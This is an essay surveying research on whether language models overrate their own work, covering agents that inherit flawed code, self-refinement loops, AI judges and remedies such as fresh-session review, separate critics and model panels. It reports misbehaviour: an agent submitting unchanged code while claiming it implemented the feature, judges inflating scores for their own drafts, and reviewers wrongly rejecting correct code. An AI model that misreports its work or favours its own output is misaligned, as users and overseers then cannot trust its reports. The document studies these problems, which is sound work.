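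In most of the cases, the work was changes to a code repository, and it looked nearly complete. The typical case already passed 98.4% of the tests. Yet all five agents did far worse on these tasks when they inherited the changes than when they began with the untouched repository:

| Agent | Success from the untouched repository | Success from inherited work | Failed runs that left exactly the same tests failing |
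|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |

The agents could usually complete the missing work. When they started from the untouched repository, they passed 73% to 88% of the tests that the inherited work failed. They looked at the inherited changes in every run, but no agent discarded them and started over. In failed runs, they kept 86% to 99% of the lines the first agent had written. They often opened files that the first agent had wrongly left alone, but rarely changed them.

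Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. The agent lets the existing work define what remains to be done instead of checking that work against the request. Three of the agents had success rates 14 to 23 percentage points lower in runs where they kept more of the inherited work than usual. GPT-6-Sol was more critical, identifying the fault and trying to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs the researchers examined, compared with at most 2 of 30 for the Gemini, Qwen and GLM agents.

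These agents showed no sign of rejecting work because someone else did it, but they couldn't know who had done it. An agent might have assumed that the changes were the user's, and a careful programmer doesn't delete a client's unsaved work without asking. It might also have assumed that the changes were its own. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash read the inherited code, ran tests that all passed, and submitted without changing any files, with the closing message "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

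An agent that accepts existing changes in this way could therefore be trusting an outsider, respecting the user or mistaking the changes for its own. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a sentence to the request that credits the changes to another company's agent, to the user or to the agent's own earlier session. If agents rewrote more of the code when told that it came from another company's agent, they would have a not-invented-here bias that did not show when the files were unlabelled.

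## Revising one's own draft

*Blind in one eye* (Baer and Brown, 2012) reports two experiments on which suggestions people take from others. People with a strong sense of ownership readily adopted suggestions that added to their idea but avoided those that removed part of it. In the second experiment, Baer and Brown traced this to a sense of personal loss and the bad feeling that followed. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Let it go!* (2012), people with little attachment to an idea accepted cuts and rejected additions.

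A model with the same bias would make its drafts longer each time it revised them, though a general preference for longer text would have the same effect. No one seems to have tested whether models treat additions and cuts differently. Researchers have mostly asked whether a model can improve its own draft at all.

### The self-refinement loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which one model writes, criticises and rewrites, with a separate prompt for each job. In one example, the model writes a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then criticises the program as slow and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it uses in the rewrite. Each time it rewrites, the model sees its earlier drafts and critiques. The loop ends when the critique indicates that the draft is good enough, or after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in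 these experiments.

Overrating could do harm at several points:

| Step | What the model does | Possible harm from overrating |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Looks for faults in the draft | Misses a flaw |
| Rewrite | Applies the critique | Refuses a good fix |
| Choice of version (in some loops) | Compares the new draft with the old one | Keeps the worse version |
| Stop | Decides whether the draft needs more work | Stops too soon |

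An ownership bias should affect a model's decision to stop revising more than its choice between two of its own drafts. Suppose the model adds two points to anything it wrote, and the revision loop stops when a draft scores 8. A draft that deserves a 6 gets an 8, so the loop stops immediately. When the model compares two of its own drafts, both get the extra two points, so their ranking doesn't change.

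### Early gains and a rebuttal

Self-refinement helped GPT-4 a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on maths:

| Task | First draft | After self-refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in a dialogue (share judges preferred) | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Text that must use up to 30 given concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making code faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School maths problems | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The failure on maths problems began at the critique step. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although it solved only about 75% of the problems. It must therefore have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong solutions. The gains from revision rose above five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

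Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that unaided revision could make answers worse. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies had reported improvements because they used the answer key to stop the revision as soon as the model was right.

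Huang and colleagues also questioned the gain on the task with given concepts, because the critique prompt gave fuller instructions than the original request. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

These losses don't look like ownership bias. When GPT-3.5 changed a maths answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse, and a model that overvalued its own work would have kept more of its right answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also suspect that asking a model to review its answer makes it more likely to give a different one.

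### Self-bias over ten rounds

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrated their drafts as the loop went on. Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, and some also did maths problems and the task with given concepts. For translations, a perfect text scored 0, each minor error cost one point and each major error cost five, down to a minimum of −25. The first of their two statistics is the average amount of overrating:

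Bias = average of (model's score − true score)

A bias of zero can hide a lopsided pattern. If a model overrates three translations by 2 points each and underrates a fourth by 6, its bias is zero even though it overrated most of them. The second statistic, distance skewness, detects this. Each x below is the model's score minus the true score for one text, and the sums run over every pair of texts, including each text paired with itself:

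Distance skewness = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ|) ÷ (sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

The result is 0 when overrating and underrating are symmetric, and 1 when the model overrates every text by the same amount. For the four translations in the example, it is 1 − 48/72, or about 0.33.

Xu and colleagues mostly used an automatic measure of translation quality as the true score, but a graduate student also scored a sample of the Yoruba translations by hand:

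| Model | Bias, first draft | Bias, after ten rounds | Skewness, first draft | Skewness, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. In one case, GPT-4 mistranslated a sentence about mice that had recovered from diabetes, writing that healthy rats had developed it. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", but left the mistake in place. GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score started and ended at −11.

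Part of this growth would occur without any favouritism. The loop accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. When scores contain random errors, that rule keeps versions that happened to score too high, so the overrating builds up with each round. This selection effect was large in another of their experiments, where Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.75 when it scored a single translation and 20.9 for the translation it scored highest out of 32. A judge with noisy scores would have the same problem when choosing among someone else's translations.

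The researchers came closer to testing favouritism by having models paraphrase translations from a separate system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. The paraphrases were generally worse, but the models judged them to be better, so their scores became more generous relative to the quality of the text. This fits a preference for familiar wording, which does not require a sense of ownership.

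GPT-4 could often fix its translations once a separate tool had found the errors. Xu and colleagues used a tool that compared each draft with a reference translation and reported the location and severity of each error, without correcting it. With this feedback, GPT-4 correctly translated the text about diabetic mice in two rounds, and the score from human raters rose from −11 to −1.

### Newer models and the missing critique

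The models in those studies are long out of date, but their successors also had more trouble finding faults than fixing them. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems in fields such as law, maths and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. Working alone for up to five turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, and both it and GPT-5 finished with low scores. When told which requirements their answers had missed, most large models scored above 90% by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, a gain of almost 80 points.

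That contrast overstates how bad the models are at seeing their own faults. The checklist was also the marking scheme, so the feedback revealed the grading criteria as well as the errors. Self-refinement also worked better on some tasks than others. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to competition maths problems but gained only 0.8 points on the new benchmark.

By September 2026, large models could repair many faults without help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers damaged good answers and asked models to improve them. A large model fixed the problem 86.3% of the time unaided and 95.6% of the time with user feedback. Feedback raised a small model's rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. On more natural examples, it raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89%.

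A damaged answer contains a mistake the model might never have made, which should make the mistake easier to spot. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes another 2026 study of models correcting their own errors, in which weaker models corrected a larger share than stronger ones did, because the errors that stronger models still make are deeper. A capable model may therefore be good at repairing drafts in general but poor at repairing its own.

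### Fixes that a program had verified

A model that misses a flaw may not understand the problem well enough to see it. To test for reluctance to change a draft, Guey and Bougault showed models edits that a program had already verified as fixes. The drafts had to follow simple instructions, such as avoiding commas or adding a postscript, so the researchers told models to rush some drafts so that more would fail. Each fix repaired a fault without breaking any other instruction.

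An initial pilot varied only the label on each draft. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 44.3% of the good edits when the drafts were labeled as their own and 43.5% when the same drafts were labeled as another AI model's. The pilot covered only 11 drafts and offered several similar fixes for each. In about half of the refusals, the model said that another edit had already dealt with the problem, so the low acceptance rates had little to do with authorship.

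The later tests used real authorship and offered one fix per draft. The model that had written the draft decided whether to accept the fix in the same conversation, where the draft appeared as its own turn. A different model made the same decision in a new conversation, where the prompt neutrally called the text "a draft response". Neither model was told that a program had approved the fix. In a second pilot with 27 drafts, authors and non-authors both accepted 84.0% of the fixes.

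The main test had 85 drafts by four models, and each decision was run three times:

| Author of the draft | Drafts | Author refused the fix | Fresh model refused the fix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 points |
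| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 points |

The test found no sign that models defend their own drafts. Such a bias would produce a positive gap, but the overall gap was slightly negative, with a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7 points.

The interval seems to rule out much defensiveness, but the comparison was not quite fair because the fresh models differed in strictness. Author models in all four families refused fixes at about the same rate, while the fresh models' refusal rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Llama's gap of −28.2 points therefore mostly reflects the strictness of the models that judged its drafts. Where the fresh models were lenient, the gap was slightly positive. Guey and Bougault suggest having every other family judge each draft. Using the author model itself in a fresh context would remove the difference in strictness altogether.

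The researchers also chose older and weaker models on purpose, because the best models rarely break such simple instructions. A rule about commas leaves little room for taste, and a model might be more protective of its draft if asked to drop an essay's central argument. With only 85 drafts, the study could not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points.

When authors did refuse a fix, they nearly always criticised the fix itself. One author objected that inserting a required name would ruin a limerick's rhyme scheme. GPT-4o mini classed 38 of the 39 refusals as objections of this kind and one as a simple preference for the original. The objections may be sincere criticism that any reader would make, or they may be excuses, since a person defending a draft would also give reasons. The researchers didn't classify the fresh models' refusals for comparison.

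The result is compatible with the inflated ratings that Khullar and colleagues found when models judged patches that appeared in their own turn, because a model can overrate a draft when asked for a score and still accept a specific fix that someone shows it.

### Correct feedback that changes nothing

Models sometimes fail to benefit from good feedback even when they appear to accept it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, had models attempt problems in maths, science and general knowledge. A second model with access to nearly complete correct answers explained what was wrong, and the first model tried again, for up to ten rounds. The models improved but levelled off below the accuracy that the feedback should have allowed.

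The researchers used o4-mini to sort the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong at the end. Between 63% and 100% of these failures came from not applying the feedback, depending on the task and on whether Claude reasoned first. Most of the others came from faulty feedback. Yet when the researchers asked the models whether they understood the feedback, the models answered yes more than 95% of the time, and they said just as readily that they would update their beliefs.

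Confidence predicted which answers would resist correction. The researchers sampled 50 answers to a question and measured how much they varied, using a quantity called semantic entropy. It is zero when all 50 answers agree and about 0.69 when they split evenly between two. To measure the benefit of feedback, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a model achieved:

Improvement rate = (final accuracy − initial accuracy) ÷ (1 − initial accuracy)

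A model that goes from 40% to 70% has an improvement rate of 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. The rate was close to zero when the 50 sampled answers nearly all agreed, and between 0.4 and 0.8 when they varied most. Part of this link may come from how confidence was measured, because *Feedback Friction* sampled the answers after the model had seen the feedback. A model that repeats the same wrong answer 50 times at that point counts as confident, but it has already failed to use the feedback.

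Making the models' answers more random hardly helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried worked better, though accuracy still fell short. Neither the popularity of the subject nor the number of reasoning steps explained the resistance, and different models got stuck on different questions.

These results don't show that models are attached to their first answers because they produced them. The experiment never had a model correct another model's wrong answer, so it can't separate the effect of ownership from the effects of confidence or an inability to solve the problem.

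### Giving way to a user

Other models change their answers too easily. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected cases where a model disagreed with another one. They then presented the other model's answer in several ways, either beside the original in a single message or as a user's reply to it. When the original answer was wrong, the opposing one was always right. The table gives averages for the eight models:

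| How the opposing answer arrived | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer for the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the original, for the model to judge | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| As a formal rebuttal with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| As a formal rebuttal with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| As a casual remark such as "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 92.9% |

The last two rows contain almost the same information. The formal version asked the model to assess the proposed answer and consider its own earlier analysis, while the casual version only asserted the answer. That change in wording raised the overall switching rate from 24.1% to 84.5%.

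The casual remark corrected the most errors, but it also made models abandon three-quarters of their right answers. Judging the two answers side by side gave the best balance, so Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to have it compare the answers in a new session.

These models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones under every kind of rebuttal, and they were more likely to switch when the opposing argument was better, so they weren't simply obeying. In a sample of 319 disagreements, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the quality of both arguments out of 25. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher than a model's own argument when that model switched, and 2.6 points lower when it didn't.

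The eight models are now much weaker than the best ones. Multiple-choice questions also make it easy for a model to give way, since it only has to repeat a letter. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the model had to use the feedback to solve the problem again. That difference may explain how models can be both compliant and hard to correct, since a model can agree that its proof has a gap without being able to fill it.

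### Why models refuse corrections

Confidence and competence explain more of these refusals to revise than ownership does. A model that keeps arriving at the same wrong answer tends to keep it even after good feedback, and a model that finds a fault in a proposed fix will often reject it. Neither depends on who wrote the draft. The form of the correction also matters, since a model may ignore a bare answer in a formal review but accept it from an insistent user.

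Authorship may still influence a model's judgment when it is unsure. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma no longer tended to stick with its first answer when the prompt credited that answer to another model. The questions were about the latitudes of cities, and the model often had little other evidence to use. A fix checked by a program gives a model much better evidence, which could be why authorship made no detectable difference in Guey and Bougault's test.

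In a self-refinement loop, missing a flaw is probably a bigger problem than refusing a fix. Models accepted about 85% of verified fixes to their own drafts, and large models repaired most faults when given a checklist that identified them. The blind spot that Tsui measured also shrank after a one-word prompt to reconsider. Developers therefore have more to gain from improving the critique, for instance with tests or a separate critic, than from reducing the model's bias toward its own draft.

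## Remedies drawn from research on people, and how they work on models

Scientific journals often hide authors' names from reviewers, and programmers ask a colleague to read their code before it goes into use. A developer can copy both precautions with a language model in seconds, by deleting the name or opening a new conversation. Whether they help depends on what causes the overrating. Deleting a name doesn't stop a model from favoring its own style, and a new conversation won't help it detect a mistake that it lacks the knowledge to recognize.

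### Disguising the author

When Trouche and colleagues presented people's own arguments to them as someone else's, many rejected them. The simplest equivalent for a model is to leave out the authorship label, which made the debaters in Choi and colleagues' study less deferential. A judge model may still recognise its own style, so Mahbub and Feng tried to disguise the style too.

The researchers gave models long passages, mostly fiction and magazine articles, each with a multiple-choice question. Each model picked an option and explained why, then judged its own answer against another model's. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order. They focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

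Before the judging, a model that wasn't one of the judges replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made all five of the original judges more accurate on these pairs. Mahbub and Feng give exact figures for four more:

| Judge | Chose the right answer over its own: before, after | Identified its own answer: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8%, 33.5% | 8.3%, 7.1% |
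| Kimi K2 | 28.8%, 32.2% | 67.0%, 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3%, 31.4% | 76.2%, 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6%, 63.9% | 46.2%, 42.8% |

The gains were small, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. It is also unclear whether the judges improved because they no longer recognised their work, since Mistral Small gained the most even though it had already rarely identified its own answers.

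Swapping words could also reduce self-preference just by making the answer worse. To test this, the researchers showed the same altered answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. These judges changed their preferences much less than the judges whose own answers had been altered. In 2,500 blind comparisons of original and altered answers, thirty human raters showed no preference for the originals. Lower quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect.

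Heavier rewording, in which the judge paraphrased the competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style, increased self-preference. The researchers had expected it to shrink further. Judges also became better at identifying their own answers. Mahbub and Feng conclude that a judge with no stylistic clues picks the answer it agrees with. If it believes its own answer is correct, it will prefer that answer whoever wrote it, and hiding authorship cannot prevent this without changing the answer itself. The paraphrasing may also have made the competitor's explanation less clear, which would also have increased self-preference.

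Disguise can also make a judge less accurate when its own answer is the better one. With those cases included, six of the nine judges became more accurate overall, by up to 5.4 points, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

The method also worked on code. An outside model rewrote the judge's programs in a different style, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that gave different results in tests. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5, it chose the correct one 55% of the time after the rewriting, up from 23%. The rewriting did not make it worse at recognising its own code, so here too something other than recognition may explain the improvement.

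Each disguise requires one extra call to another model and a check that the meaning hasn't changed. Replacing two words with synonyms may do little to hide a text's origin from the best models of late 2026, which can nearly always tell which company's model wrote a text.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

In Staw's investment experiment, students put less money into a failing division if a predecessor had chosen it than if they had chosen it themselves. A new conversation puts a model in the successor's position, with the same abilities but no record of having done the work. This removes the effects of the answer appearing in the model's own turn and of any visible effort, but not the effect of familiar style. Moving the answer into the user's message achieves part of this without a new conversation.

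The best evidence for a fresh context comes from Khullar and colleagues, whose judges separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in a fresh context and less well when asked in a follow-up question. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh context also helps a model find specific errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, including Python functions, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed them under four conditions, three times each.

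Song measured precision, the share of reported errors that were planted ones, and recall, the share of planted errors that the review found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
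| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The F1 scores are averages over individual reviews, so they can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns. A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over single reviews too. Song later found that 92% of the findings in one of the single-review runs appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they might not have been the model's unedited output. Without that run, which scored low, the advantage was no longer significant.

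The comparison is harder to interpret because Claude reviewed in Korean in the original session but in English in a new one. English may have helped it reason, but Song's program matched findings to a Korean answer key and may have missed some that were in English.

The two studies' results may differ because of what they asked the model to do. Asking for a list of errors suggests that there are some to find, whereas a model asked for a score can simply approve its work. The errors in Song's study were also planted, while Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged work they had actually produced.

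Song estimates that a fresh review takes about 5,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), while the session that produced the work often runs to more than 50,000. The reviewer lacks useful background, such as why the author chose an unusual design, but adding the original request didn't help in this experiment.

### A separate critic

A company can go further and give the critic its own instructions, tools and standards. In a system Anthropic described in a March 2026 engineering report, one Claude agent built websites and applications, and another tested and graded them. The engineer who designed the system had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person would have called it mediocre, especially in design, where no test can show whether the work is good.

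Even with the two roles separated, the critic was still generous to work by language models. In early runs it found real problems, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. But the engineer found it much easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work. The engineer did this over several rounds by reading the critic's logs, finding judgments that a person would have made differently, and rewriting its instructions.

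In one comparison, a single agent and the full system both built a program for making retro video games. The single agent's version looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system's games were playable, though one level had a wall too high to jump over. The full system cost more than twenty times as much.

That comparison doesn't isolate the separate critic's contribution, because the full system also divided the work into stages with agreed tests and had a planner that expanded the one-sentence request into a list of 16 features. In the design work, the first drafts were better than usual before the critic had seen them, apparently because the builder had also read the grading criteria.

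The need for a critic also depends on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the builder could do more tasks reliably alone, and the critic became unnecessary for those tasks. The critic still helped with tasks at the limit of what the builder could do.

A critic that is another copy of the builder's model may share the builder's misunderstandings. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 pieces of work to models from other companies. The best of them, GPT-5.4, had an F1 score of 32.3%, not significantly higher than Claude's 28.6% in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24.0%.

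The two models did find partly different errors. In one run, Claude found 56 of the 150 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common:

Errors found by either = 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, or 56.7%

Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% between them. However, replacing one of two GPT-5.4 reviews with Claude's brought no significant gain, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. The better reviewer also depended on the material, with Claude stronger on code and GPT-5.4 on tutorials.

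An outside reviewer makes its own mistakes. About 9% of the false alarms from the other companies' models seemed to come from gaps in the models' knowledge, and in most of these the model claimed that a real tool or feature didn't exist. A developer who acted on such a report would damage correct work.

### Warnings and considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that many biases come from failing to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current belief. They tested this in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Considering the opposite improved people's judgment more than being told to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

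A plain warning can still help a language model when the bias has a visible trigger. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three models on seven biases, such as trusting an answer because it cites an invented expert. Some judges read a warning about the bias first. Others used self-critique, in which they gave a verdict, checked it for signs of the bias and then decided again. The warning raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on answers with fake authorities from 78.8% to 90.6%, while self-critique raised it to 84.4%. During self-critique, Claude often identified a citation as fake but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

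Yin and colleagues tested self-preference separately from the seven biases. They told Claude either that the earlier verdict was its own or that another model had given it, and this label changed its final accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Self-critique therefore seems to work here without the critic favoring its own verdict, though every judgment needs another pass.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to considering the opposite, using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Players learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule, and they test other triples to find it. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12. That triple fits the rule, but only because the rule is any three increasing numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was wrong. Of Wason's 29 participants, the six who named the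 rule at the first attempt had tested far more triples that contradicted their guess than the others had.

The models played for up to 45 rounds with similar rules. One extra instruction told them to choose a property of the last triple and test a triple with the opposite property. Another told them to look for two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement. Averaging the published results gives these success rates:

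| Models | No extra instruction | Opposite property | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that reason before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five that don't | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's main improvement, from 42% to 56%, therefore applies only to the models that reason first. Three sizes of Qwen3 appear in both rows, with reasoning on in one and off in the other, so reasoning at length seems to matter more than the choice of model. The instructions also made most of the reasoning models write more, which raises the cost.

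Training can build this habit into a model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under the opposite-property instruction, then gave it competition maths problems. When told an answer was wrong, it could try again, up to five times. The trained model eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% for the original. A larger model improved less, and its gains could have been due to chance.

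None of this directly tests attachment to one's own ideas. The models tested only their own guesses, so they may simply have become better at designing experiments. The closest equivalent for a proposal would be to ask the judge to assume the plan has failed and explain the most likely reason. To show that this reduces ownership bias, researchers would need to find that it lowers a model's scores for its own flawed plans more than its scores for equally flawed plans by others.

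Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, trained four models on 2,500 examples to judge an option's features the same way whether or not they had chosen it. In one test, a model chose among five options and then described the options' neutral features. Another model scored each description from −5 (unfavourable) to +5 (favourable). Before training, GPT-4o mini's descriptions averaged 1.76 for the chosen option and −2.54 for the others, a gap of 4.30 points. Training reduced the gap to 0.23.

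Some of the original gap may reflect the model's existing preferences rather than bias. As with Chen and Risen's posters, a model may choose an option partly because it prefers features that the researchers consider neutral, and then describe those features favorably. Assigning features to the options at random doesn't prevent this, because the model still picks the combination it prefers.

A prompt can reduce one form of the bias while increasing another. One prompt the researchers tested used counterfactual reasoning, or thinking through how things might have been otherwise. It made descriptions fairer in all four models, but in three of them it increased the bias in a memory test of which option had which feature. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap in recall accuracy between positive features of chosen and rejected options grew from 6 to 49 percentage points. Training reduced the bias in both tests,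 much as trading experience weakened the endowment effect in List's experiments, but it requires suitable examples and access to a service that can retrain the model.

### Steering the judge's internal activity

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it judges, which has no equivalent in research on people. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. The majority view of three outside models served as the standard for which summary was better. The researchers then calculated a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents the difference between two patterns of activity:

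Steering vector = average activity during unbiased choices − average activity during biased choices

Adding a small multiple of this vector to the model's activity pushes it towards the unbiased pattern. The researchers also found a vector by optimisation, adjusting the numbers until the model preferred the other summary in cases where it had wrongly chosen its own. They compared both with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the model permanently. The table shows how many choices each method reversed, with results for vectors built from prompts that didn't identify the authors:

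| Method | Wrong choices of its own summary | Right choices of its own summary | Right choices of the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged vector mostly pushed the judge away from its own summary, whether or not that summary was better. Suppose a judge chooses its own summary 100 times and is wrong 30 times. The optimised vector would correct about 29 of the wrong choices but make about 33 of the right ones wrong. Fine-tuning would correct about 15 and make about 8 wrong, so it would leave the judge more accurate even though it removes only half of the bias.

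Adding a reminder about self-preference to the prompt corrected none of the wrong choices. The published table also shows the reminder reversing every correct choice of the model's own summary. That is hard to believe, and the figure may instead be the share of choices that stayed the same. Either way, the reminder didn't help, perhaps because a small model can't easily tell when its preference comes from self-favouritism, which is much harder to notice than a fake citation.

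Steering adds little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to users of their best models. The experiment also covered only one small, old model and one type of task.

### Panels of different models

A panel reduces the effect of any one judge. The mathematical argument for panels dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, if each voter is right more often than not and votes independently.

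Language models fail the second condition. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The standard was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth from the average correlation between the models' errors:

Effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

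Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges already provided about 2.0, so the last four added only about 0.2. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time, and the best single model agreed 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

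A developer usually doesn't know in advance which judge is best, so a panel can still be the safer choice. Kohli points out that earlier work favouring panels compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best judge. Some of the errors the judges share may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently.

Kohli's judges weren't assessing their own work, so the experiment doesn't measure how well panels control self-preference. Panels should do better at that, because a judge that always votes for itself has only one vote in nine. But the other judges may still be partial. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues tested, judges from all four model families favoured models from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges also overrate weaker models that share their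 mistakes, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

Mahbub and Feng recommend excluding a model from judging its own work and taking a majority vote among judges that give consistent verdicts. Excluding other models from its family as well would address the family bias. If the aim is to find errors, a developer should combine the reviewers' findings rather than take a vote, because a vote would discard a real error that only one reviewer reported.

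### When a critic becomes too harsh

A developer may respond to lenient reviews by telling the critic to be ruthless. The critic will then probably approve less bad work, but it may also reject more good work, because a stricter standard doesn't by itself make it better at telling good work from bad.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the requirements. The models often rejected correct code. They made more misjudgments when asked to explain their verdict and propose a fix, although many developers would expect such a prompt to make a reviewer more careful. In the longest prompt, the verdict comes before the explanation and the fix, so being asked to describe a fault may be enough to make a model report one.

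People also overcorrect, and a warning about bias can change their judgment without making it more accurate. *The smell of bias* describes three studies with 333 students. Those who were told outright that their judgment was biased corrected it in every condition, while those told to correct only if they sensed a bias did so when its source was obvious but not when it was subtle. In *Bidirectional correction in social judgments* (2013), a hint about possible bias led people to rate some groups more favourably and others less favourably.

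Telling a model to be harder on its own work is riskiest when the model already underrates itself. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers that two outside judges had scored as about equally good, and found that nine of 20 models were biased against their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose its own answer in 19% of these pairs, less than half the 42% rate at which it consistently chose a given answer when both came from other models. Telling it to be harder on its own work would probably make its judgments less accurate. Asking judges to compare answers on five separate qualities doesn't assume that a model favours itself, and it reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the models Yang and colleagues tried it on.

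For code, Jin and Chen propose checking the critic's objection by running tests on both the original code and the critic's corrected version. If the original passes and the correction adds nothing, the objection was probably mistaken. For work that can't be tested this way, a developer needs a sample that people have already judged, with good and bad examples by both the model and others. The developer can then check whether a new instruction reduces unfair approvals without causing more unfair rejections, much as Anthropic's engineer tuned a critic against human judgment.

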